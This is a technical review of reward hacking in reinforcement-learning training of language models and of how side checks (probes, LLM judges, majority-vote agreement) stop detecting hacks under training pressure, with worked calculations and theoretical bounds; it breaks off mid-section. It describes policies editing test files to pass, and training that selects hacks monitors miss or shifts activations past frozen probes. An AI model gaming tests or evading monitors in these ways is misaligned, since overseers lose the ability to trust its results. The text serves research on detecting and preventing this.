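# When side checks for reward hacking stop working under training pressure

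## Side checks, reward hacking and how the link between them is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. A *rollout* is one complete output or episode that the policy produces during training. Its score is a *proxy reward*, because it stands in imperfectly for what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups the usual proxy rewards by source: a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer; an AI judge; or a verifier, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests.

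*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward without doing what the designer wants. Developers who worry about it often add a second signal meant to catch hacks, such as the verdict of another model that reads the policy's code. They usually measure how well this signal identifies hacks before training starts. But training changes the policy, and the signal can stop detecting hacks even though the policy still hacks.

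Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about three rooms but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot receives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

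The standard example of reward hacking in language models is code. A programmer describes a problem, supplies some visible tests and rewards the policy when they pass. The policy can solve the problem, or it can write something that passes the tests without solving it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a testbed where both are possible and a computer can tell them apart exactly. The policy must combine a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A hack is a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

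Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward only to count hacks, which makes it a *held-out test*, a test of the real goal that never affects training. Without it, they would have seen only a rising proxy reward. In their final evaluation, one model with seven billion parameters hacked on 96% of problems.

Few tasks allow such an exact count. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 larger programming tasks, with visible tests that exercise each feature alone and hidden tests that combine the features. It measures hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. Frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps remained. As Khalifa and colleagues warn, code with ordinary bugs can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so this gap includes honest failures as well as hacking.

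### How a reward changes the policy

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (*GRPO*), a common training algorithm. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its use in a large run in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For each question, the policy writes 16 answers, and a fixed rule scores them. The researchers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, having found them prone to hacking in large runs. GRPO calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. An update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

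Suppose 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Because only differences within the group count, a group whose answers all earn the same reward adds nothing to the update, however many of them are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about reward design.

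Most such runs also include a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the model as it stood before training. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL term is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. β can be small; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Guo and colleagues used 0.001. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so in their run the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

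### Kinds of side check

A *side check* is any second signal, apart from the task reward, that hacking should fail. The kind that takes the fewest resources compares several answers from the same policy. Correct answers to a math problem match while mistakes tend to differ, so the most common answer is right more often than a single one. Guo and colleagues report that on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, single answers from their R1-Zero model were right 77.9% of the time, and a vote among sampled answers raised that to 86.7%. The model's reward depended on correctness and format, not on agreement.

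Another side check is agreement between reward models. A designer trains several models to predict the same preferences. An output that exploits a quirk of one model should score lower with the others, so a wide spread of scores may indicate reward hacking.

*Monitors* read a rollout or the model's internal activity and flag suspected hacking. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score another model's output. Some monitors read the policy's *written reasoning*, the text that many models produce before an answer, where a plan to game the tests may appear in plain words.

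Each of these checks depends on an assumption about hacks, such as that they disagree with one another or that they leave a trace in the activations or the text. An assumption that holds for the policy it was tested on may fail for the policy that training produces.

A side check used only to observe logs its output and doesn't change the policy's updates. A check is *in the loop* when its result affects the policy's reward or updates, through a penalty for flagged rollouts, a bonus for agreement, or a filter that drops flagged rollouts from the batch. A check that only observes can still go wrong because the policy changes for other reasons, but when a check is in the loop, the updates also favor behavior it does not flag. The distinction is less clear if developers read the log and keep the training run with the fewest flags, because that choice also favors policies the check rarely flags.

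### Recall, false positives and decoupling

*Recall* is the share of hacks that a check flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest rollouts that it flags. Most monitors return a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a rollout is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) chose thresholds for their probes and LLM judges that gave a 5% false positive rate on validation data.

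*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a check's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest rollout (0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ordering). It can hide losses at the strict thresholds people use in practice. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran probes for harmful requests on updated versions of a model and found a median AUROC loss of only 0.024, but a median recall loss of ten percentage points at a 1% false positive rate.

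*Decoupling* means that a side check loses its statistical link to hacking while hacking continues. A made-up example with 1,000 rollouts before training and 1,000 after shows how this changes the numbers a developer is likely to watch.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 600 |
| Honest rollouts | 900 | 400 |
| Hacks that the check flags | 90 | 30 |
| Honest rollouts that the check flags | 45 | 20 |
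| All flags | 135 | 50 |
| Recall | 90% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |

The number of flags falls from 135 to 50 while the number of hacks rises sixfold to 600. If the check had kept its original recall, it would have flagged 540 of those hacks. After training, the check is completely decoupled from hacking, meaning that it flags hacks and honest rollouts at the same rate, so a flag carries no information about whether a rollout is a hack.

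An audit of only the flagged rollouts would probably miss the problem, because the share of them that are real hacks falls only from 67% (90 of 135) before training to 60% (30 of 50) afterwards. But after training, 60% of the whole batch are hacks, so the flag finds them no better than a random draw would. The change is visible in the unflagged rollouts, where the share of hacks rises from about 1% (10 of 865) to 60% (570 of 950).

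Correcting for known errors makes the estimate worse here. The usual correction estimates the share of hacks as the flag rate minus the false positive rate, divided by recall minus the false positive rate. Before training, this correctly gives (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 10%. If the developer applies the same error rates after training, it gives (5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 0%, even though the batch contains 600 hacks.

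Error rates can change like this even when nobody trains against the check. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, applied unchanged LLM judges to 35 public submissions from coding agents. The judges accepted failed patches more often when the agent was more capable. When Li corrected the judges' verdicts on a new agent using error rates measured on its predecessor, the error in comparing the two agents rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, though part of such an increase is sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies. Recall and false positive rate therefore depend on both the check and the policy being checked, so a figure from before training is evidence of how the check performs on the policy as it was then.

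### Four explanations of a quiet check

When flags or scores fall during training, the hacking may have stopped, either because the penalty worked or because the policy found honest solutions that earn more reward. A held-out test can confirm this if it shows that hacks fell along with the flags and that the check still catches most of the few that remain.

Alternatively, training may have selected hacks that the check already missed. In the example, the check missed 10 of the 100 early hacks. Suppose those 10 belong to a type that the check never catches, and the other 90 to a type that it always catches. If 570 of the 600 later hacks are of the missed type and 30 are of the caught type, the totals match the table even though the mix of hacks has changed and the check's treatment of each type has not. GRPO can cause such a shift quickly. Suppose all 4 rollouts that earn 1 in the earlier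 group of 16 are hacks. If the check flags 3 of them and a penalty cancels their reward, the advantage of the one it missed rises from about 1.7 to about 3.9.

The policy may also learn new behavior that the check misses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a clear example involving harmful answers rather than reward hacks. The experimenters trained models directly to lower a probe's score. When the probe stayed frozen, the model's activations moved across its decision boundary and the harmful answers continued. When the experimenters kept refitting the probe during training, harmful answers declined, and a fresh probe could still separate harmful from harmless text afterwards.

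Finding out whether training produced a new behavior or selected an existing one requires a comparison with the starting model. Wong and colleagues make this comparison for probes by scoring the trained policy's responses twice, once on its own activations and once on the original model's. If the probe misses a hack even on the original model's activations, the probe had that flaw from the start. If the score drops only on the trained policy's activations, the policy has learned to shift its representations. For a judge that reads only text, the corresponding question is whether the starting policy ever wrote hacks of that type. This is harder to settle, because a type that appears once in a million rollouts will look new in a sample of a thousand.

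Finally, the check may have lost its meaning for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as drift. Duan trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after routine updates that put no pressure on the models to evade them. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the probes, depending on the method, had lost at least 0.05 in AUROC. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, about 2% had. In a follow-up on repairs, realigning the new activations with the old ones restored every stale probe that needed it, without new labels, so the information had moved but was still there. The information may not always survive, however. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that freshly trained probes also lost accuracy after one training method, a sign that the information itself was gone. It concludes that anyone who uses probes to monitor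 a model still in training must recalibrate them as standard procedure.

A check can also miss failures because a program misreads the judge's answer. If the judge answers CORRECT or INCORRECT and the program searches for the string CORRECT, it finds a match in both and counts every failure as a pass. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of models that give in when users object, used a judge with these labels and matched whole words, which avoids this error. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much a judge's verdicts change when its prompt is reworded, counts refusals and garbled replies separately from verdicts, because a judge that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score for consistency.

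Developers can guard against some of these faults by running the check at intervals on a fixed set of labeled outputs. If the results change, the judge or the program around it has changed. Li points out that the fixed outputs came from earlier policies, so the test cannot detect errors that the new policy's outputs cause. To find such errors, someone has to label a sample of current rollouts, including those that the check did not flag.

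## Why optimization can separate a check from what it used to measure

If a policy earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 2 whenever a side check flags it, training maximizes the combined score. That score is an imperfect proxy reward because it is too high for every hack that passes the tests without being flagged. The theory of imperfect proxy rewards therefore also applies to side checks.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the central process as amplification. An error that is rare under the base policy (the policy before training) can become common during training because optimization favors the outputs that benefit from it. Wang and colleagues say these errors occur mainly on outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data. A correlation measured before the policy was trained is weak evidence about such outputs because the measurement included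 few of them.

### How strict the conditions for a safe proxy are

Skalse and colleagues defined hackable proxies and also asked when a proxy is *unhackable*. In their cleaning-robot example, a proxy that rewards cleaning the bedroom as well as the attic is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

Without that proviso, the robot may also act at random, and the proxy becomes hackable. For example, switching from a policy of cleaning only the kitchen to one of cleaning only the attic, and only on half the days, raises the expected proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

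By the general theorem, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two reward functions differ in more than scale, some small shift in those frequencies raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, does not change this result. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but a language model's possible policies are not a finite list, because its output probabilities can shift by any small amount.

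The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It assumes nothing about the path training takes, which makes the result general but limits what follows from it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward that training would never find. The theorem implies that an imperfect check cannot be completely safe under unlimited optimization. How much optimization is safe depends on the size and kind of the check's errors.

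### Why the true reward can rise first and fall later

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the entries in this list, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. The angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards disagree, and at 0° they rank all policies identically.

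The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, because no frequency can drop below zero. Suppose training always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°, the true reward also rises while the policy is inside the solid. When the policy reaches a face, it can only continue along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy reward, but it may lower the true one. The policy turns again at each further face, and after each turn the same amount of movement raises the proxy reward less, which makes a fall in true reward more likely.

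The researchers tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with many random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments.

A designer who knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ can also use the geometry to decide when to stop training. A step at angle φ to the proxy direction could lower some possible true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum, which is half the maximum for θ = 30°. This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer's figure for θ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also requires occupancy measures, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to be computationally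 demanding and noisy to estimate in large environments.

### Why rare, very large errors do the most damage

Two proxies with the same average error can behave very differently under optimization if one of them occasionally makes enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a simple model:

measure = goal + error

They assume the error is statistically independent of the goal. They then keep only the candidates that score highest on the measure, say the top 1%, and calculate whether the measure still correlates with the goal among them.

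When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, selecting for a higher measure keeps raising the goal, because very large errors are so rare that a high measure usually comes with a high goal. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the goal, then on average 80% of a candidate's lead over the mean comes from the goal, however large the lead. Among the selected candidates, the correlation between the measure and the goal shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly.

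The result changes when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a distribution in which very large values are far more common. Past some point, candidates can reach the top only through large errors, and the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative. A bad candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass the same threshold. With a power law, the larger the error needed, the further candidates that pass overshoot on average, so among them, worse candidates score higher on average. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises, then falls sharply back to its value without selection. If the goal also follows a power law, the measure stays reliable when the goal's tail is thicker than the error's.

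El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how strictly a designer can safely select candidates when errors are thick-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the designer should keep at least about the top half of the candidates. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that the error is independent of the goal, and the outcome can be much worse if it isn't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet stricter selection drives the expected goal down without limit.

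A KL penalty does not always remove the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error and otherwise behaves as before, so its true reward hardly changes. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. In the paper's tests, the scores of two open reward models were broadly consistent with light tails.

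That finding offers limited reassurance about side checks because it assumes that errors are independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, and it plainly doesn't in tasks with pass/fail tests, where a hack is by definition an output with a high proxy reward and a low true one. The proxy reward in these tasks is at most 1, so no error can be enormous, but all the large errors occur on bad outputs.

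### What a correlation under the base policy guarantees

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the evidence designers usually have, that the proxy worked well on ordinary behavior. Their Definition 4.1 calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions the base policy visits. Under Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

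One of their examples is a traffic simulator. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when cars drive as people usually do. A policy that maximizes average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so this behavior had almost no effect on the original correlation between average speed and short commutes.

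Theorem 5.1 limits the damage. With each gain measured against the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, it states:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

D is the *chi-squared divergence* of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. To calculate it, divide the new probability of each state and action by its base probability, average this ratio over the new policy's behavior, and subtract 1. Maximizing the right-hand side amounts to maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√D, with

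λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The coefficient is 0.44σ for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87σ for a correlation of 0.5.

The theorem assumes that the new policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy, and using it requires a value for r. It rules out reward hacking only where the right-hand side is at least zero, and training may not be able to raise that side above zero.

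Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when training makes rare outputs more likely. If an output becomes 425 times as likely, it contributes log 425, or about 6, to the average that defines KL divergence, and 424 to the average that defines chi-squared divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. In all five, training without a penalty pushed the true reward below the base policy's. In the language-model environment, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37 and the unpenalized policy 9.16. A KL penalty gave 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty 16.94, a small difference given the variation between runs. In a simulation of insulin dosing, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. Penalizing changes in the occupancy measure beat the base policy, but penalizing changes in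 the dose chosen at each step never did, because small changes in dose add up to very different glucose levels. These results use the coefficient that gave each kind of penalty the highest true reward, which a developer normally cannot observe.

### Training against the worst reward that fits the evidence

Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For any policy, they find that worst reward with a formula, which gives a sharper guarantee in the same units:

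true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(D − proxy gain²)

For a policy with a proxy gain of 0.8, a D of 1 and an r of 0.9, Theorem 5.1 guarantees a true gain of 0.40 and the new formula guarantees 0.46. If r is 0.5 instead, both figures are negative, so neither formula rules out hacking.

The table compares the two methods. Rewards are standardized so that the base policy scores 0, and the worst case leaves out behavior that the base policy never showed.

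| Environment | Worst case, Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case, Liu and colleagues | True reward, Laidlaw and colleagues | True reward, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | 16.91 | 12.70 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −1.04 | 1.25 |
| Insulin dosing | −27.5 | −1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Language model | −1.84 | −0.10 | 8.30 | 5.38 |

The worst case improved in all four environments, as expected from a method that optimizes it directly, but the actual true reward fell in two of them. Some of the worst-case figures are enormous because a reward can be disastrous in situations the base policy rarely enters, and those situations barely affect the correlation.

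The method also needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one. The choice has large effects. In the traffic simulator, the base policy's true reward was −1,004 on the original scale. Training with r set to 0.3 improved this to −750, but training with r set to 0.9 worsened it to −1,337. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value or estimating r from a sample of behavior for which someone can supply the true reward.

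### A penalty applied to three kinds of rollout

A made-up coding task shows what these results mean for a side check. An honest attempt passes some of the tests and gets a reward of 0.35, while a hack passes all of them and gets 1. The check flags every detectable hack but never flags undetectable hacks or honest work. Before training, 90% of rollouts are honest, 9.9% are detectable hacks and 0.1% are undetectable hacks, so the check has a recall of 99% and no false positives. Each flag subtracts 2 from the reward, so a detectable hack gets −1.

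Suppose training includes a KL penalty of strength β, with the base policy as the reference model. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one kind of rollout to another must bring no gain. This requires that reward − β × log(new probability / base probability) be the same for every kind, which gives

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The new probabilities follow from calculating this weight for each kind and dividing by the total. For β = 0.1, the weights are:

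| Kind of rollout | Base probability | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Detectable hack | 0.099 | 2,181 | 0.0000045 |
| Undetectable hack | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Total | 1 | 2,232 | 51.8 |

Without the penalty, hacks make up 98.7% of the trained policy's rollouts, and the check would catch 99% of them. With the penalty, hacks fall to 42.5% of rollouts, but the check catches only about two in ten million of them. The penalty raises the share of undetectable hacks from 1% of all rollouts to 42.5%, because their weight stays the same while the total weight of all rollouts shrinks.

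The strength of the KL penalty changes the outcome completely:

| β | Hacking without the flag penalty | Hacking with it | Share of hacks caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.0% | 1.1% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 74.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 98.7% | 42.5% | almost none |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | almost none |

At β = 0.5, hacking falls from 10% before training to 1.1%, and the check still catches roughly 64% of what remains. At β = 0.2, hacking is still well below its level before training, but the check catches almost none of it. The check therefore fails before hacking becomes common, when a held-out test would still show an improvement.

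The results in the table follow from two ratios. The ratio of detectable to undetectable hacks is 99 × exp(−2/β), so recall depends on the size of the penalty relative to β. The ratio of undetectable hacks to honest rollouts is (1/900) × exp(0.65/β), where 0.65 is the extra reward for a hack. This second ratio doesn't depend on the penalty, so even an infinite penalty would leave hacking at 42.5% when β is 0.1.

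A better honest solution does change the second ratio. If the policy learns to earn 0.9 honestly, the extra reward for a hack shrinks to 0.1, and hacking at β = 0.1 falls from 42.5% to about 0.3%. A penalty that suppresses hacking while the policy learns the task can therefore have a lasting benefit, provided the policy is able to learn an honest solution.

The example also shows the turn that Karwowski and colleagues describe. Suppose training starts from the base policy and follows the steepest increase in penalized reward, without a KL penalty. At first, detectable hacks become rarer and honest rollouts rise from 90% to about 92%. When the probability of a detectable hack reaches zero, the policy has reached a face of the solid. After that, the reward can rise further only if undetectable hacks replace honest rollouts, so the honest share falls toward zero.

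Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. The formula describes the end point of optimization, and a run may stop well short of it. With 16 rollouts per prompt, about 98% of groups would contain no undetectable hack at first, though 1,000 groups would contain about 16 such hacks in total. A hack with a base probability of one in a billion might never appear. The effective strength of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, which GRPO changes when it normalizes them. The example has only one prompt, so it leaves out *error coherence*, the extent to which errors on different prompts push the policy in the same direction.

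### A ceiling on undetected hacks

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem applies directly to this example if "not flagged" is the proxy for "not a hack". The correlation between the two falls from 0.994 under the base policy to about 0.0003 after training with the penalty at β = 0.1. The theorem still bounds the damage, though it doesn't rule out such a collapse, and a simpler version of the argument gives a bound that doesn't require any correlation.

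Let u be the share of undetected hacks under the base policy and p their share after training. For each possible rollout, let w be its new probability divided by its base probability. Averaged over the base policy, w equals 1. Let h be 1 for an undetected hack and 0 for anything else, so that h averages u under the base policy and p under the new one. Then, with the average again taken over the base policy,

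p − u = average of (h − u) × (w − 1)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of h − u is u(1 − u), and the average square of w − 1 is the chi-squared divergence D. Therefore

p ≤ u + √(u(1 − u) × D)

In the example with β = 0.1 and the penalty, undetectable hacks contribute 0.425² / 0.001, or about 181, to D. Honest rollouts contribute about 0.4, and subtracting 1 leaves D at about 180. The ceiling is then 0.001 + √(0.001 × 0.999 × 180), or 42.5%, which matches the actual share to within a hundredth of a percentage point. At β = 0.5, D is only about 0.1, so the ceiling is 1.1%, while the actual share of undetected hacks is 0.4%.

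The argument holds regardless of how the policy was trained or whether the check was part of the training loop. Its weakness is that D grows with every kind of change, including the honest learning that training is meant to produce. By the same inequality, raising a policy's honest success rate from s to t requires a D of at least (t − s)² / (s(1 − s)). The table shows the smallest D needed to reach 90% success and the ceiling on undetected hacks that this D implies when u is 0.1%.

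| Honest success before training | Smallest D for 90% success | Ceiling on undetected hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 7.1 | 8.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 8,099 | over 100% |

A developer who limits D must set the limit at least this high for the policy to learn the task, but a policy within that limit could instead produce hacks up to the ceiling. The bound is therefore informative when training refines a skill the policy already has, but it rules nothing out for a task that the base policy almost never solves.

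Long rollouts can make D much larger. If a rollout consists of independent steps, 1 + D for the whole rollout is the product of the values for each step. A D of only 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a total D of about 21,000. At that size, even a hack with a base rate of one in a million has a ceiling of about 14%. Sampling is not a practical way to establish a base rate that low. A developer who labels 1,000 rollouts and finds no hacks that the check missed can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that u is below about 0.3%.

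## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In the coding example, a side check adjusted a task reward. Majority-vote training goes further and makes a check, agreement among the policy's own answers, the entire reward. Developers can use it on problems that have no answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, gave an early account of it for mathematics. Each training step in their runs has four parts:

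1. The policy writes 32 answers to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, a program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. A rollout earns 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise.
4. An update makes the rewarded rollouts more likely, and the updated policy supplies the votes for the next step.

None of these steps uses the correct answer. The labels also change as the policy changes, unlike a fixed set of unit tests or a frozen monitor.

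### Why agreement tracks correctness before training

Suppose a policy is right on a math problem 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A vote among 32 answers will then be right well over nine times in ten. But if the policy gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will select that answer nearly three times in four. Agreement therefore stops indicating correctness when the policy's mistakes are concentrated on one answer rather than scattered.

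Shafayat and colleagues found on three test sets that voted answers beat single answers, as Guo and colleagues had also found. Training uses this gap by moving single answers toward the voted answer.

### Gains followed by collapse

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on three problem sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 mostly harder ones from the DAPO dataset. Peak accuracy on held-out competitions was about double the base model's in all three cases. On MATH and AIME, majority-vote training did about as well as training on true labels. On DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy from true labels.

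Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. The agreement reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped at about the same point. After 1,200 steps, the policy was producing incoherent text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Training for more than two passes through the MATH data also ended in collapse.

A model can exploit this reward while still writing coherent text. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. The paper shows two rollouts from step 846, on unrelated problems. In both, the model reaches the correct result in its reasoning but then gives a different final answer, which is the same for both problems. Each rollout earned the full reward of 1 because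 all the other rollouts for its problem gave that answer too.

Once all of the model's sampled answers to each question agree, checking for disagreement catches none of the wrong ones. Further GRPO training doesn't restore the disagreement, because a group with equal rewards provides no learning signal.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the problem through tuning. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts, and tested four rewards based on the policy's confidence. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

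Using fewer problems prevented collapse, at least for as long as they trained. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more showed reward hacking. Across three random seeds, the 512-problem runs always collapsed and the 32-problem runs never did. This is surprising because the policy saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and fewer than 40 times in the set of 512.

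He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems teaches the policy isolated answers without changing its general behavior. As evidence, they report a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, compared with about twice that on 512. However, the larger divergence could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

Majority-vote training can stall when the problem set is small. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on only the AIME 2024 problems. Agreement rose much faster with majority-vote training than with true labels, and accuracy leveled off once agreement neared its maximum, at around step 125. Majority-vote training raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22%, while training on the true answers to the same problems raised it to 63%. Once every rollout for a problem gives the same wrong answer, they all receive the same reward,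 so the model learns nothing more from that problem.

### What a theory of single problems leaves out

He and colleagues prove that, on a single problem with a KL penalty of strength β, fully optimizing against a fixed label multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). For β = 1, an answer that starts with 40% of the probability would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% in successive rounds. A real update moves the probability in the same direction, but less far. The policy ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it was right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result.

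The theorem assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. If that were true, the model would settle on different answers to different problems, and its accuracy would end near that of the initial majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single answer. In the documented collapses, the model instead gives the same answer to every problem. That answer cannot have been the initial majority on all of them, so the majority must have changed on many problems, and something must have pushed them all toward the same answer. Two papers from October 2026 study how training on one problem affects the others.

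### How wrong labels can cancel out

A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems. Each problem's gradient is the direction in which its rollouts would move the model's parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares two updates on the same rollouts, one with majority-vote labels and one with true labels. The two differ only on problems where the majority is wrong.

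They split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − s) × true-label update + M

M is the part perpendicular to the true-label update. The number s measures *shrinkage*, the fraction of the true-label update that is missing. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. M is *misdirection*, and it changes where the policy goes. If R is the length of M divided by the length of the true-label update, then the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

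(1 − s) / √((1 − s)² + R²)

How large R becomes depends on how vectors add. Proposition 1 concerns B vectors with a root-mean-square length m and a mean pairwise alignment ρ, which is zero if they share no direction and 1 if they are identical:

squared length of the sum = B × m² × [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

The sum of 256 vectors of length 1 has a length of 16 if ρ is 0 and 256 if ρ is 1. Even a ρ of 0.022 gives a length of about 41, so a slight shared direction dominates the sum in a large batch.

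Proposition 2 applies this formula to the errors and to the true-label gradients. Let ε be the share of problems with a wrong majority. The subscript e marks the errors on those problems, counting only their perpendicular part, and g marks the true-label gradients:

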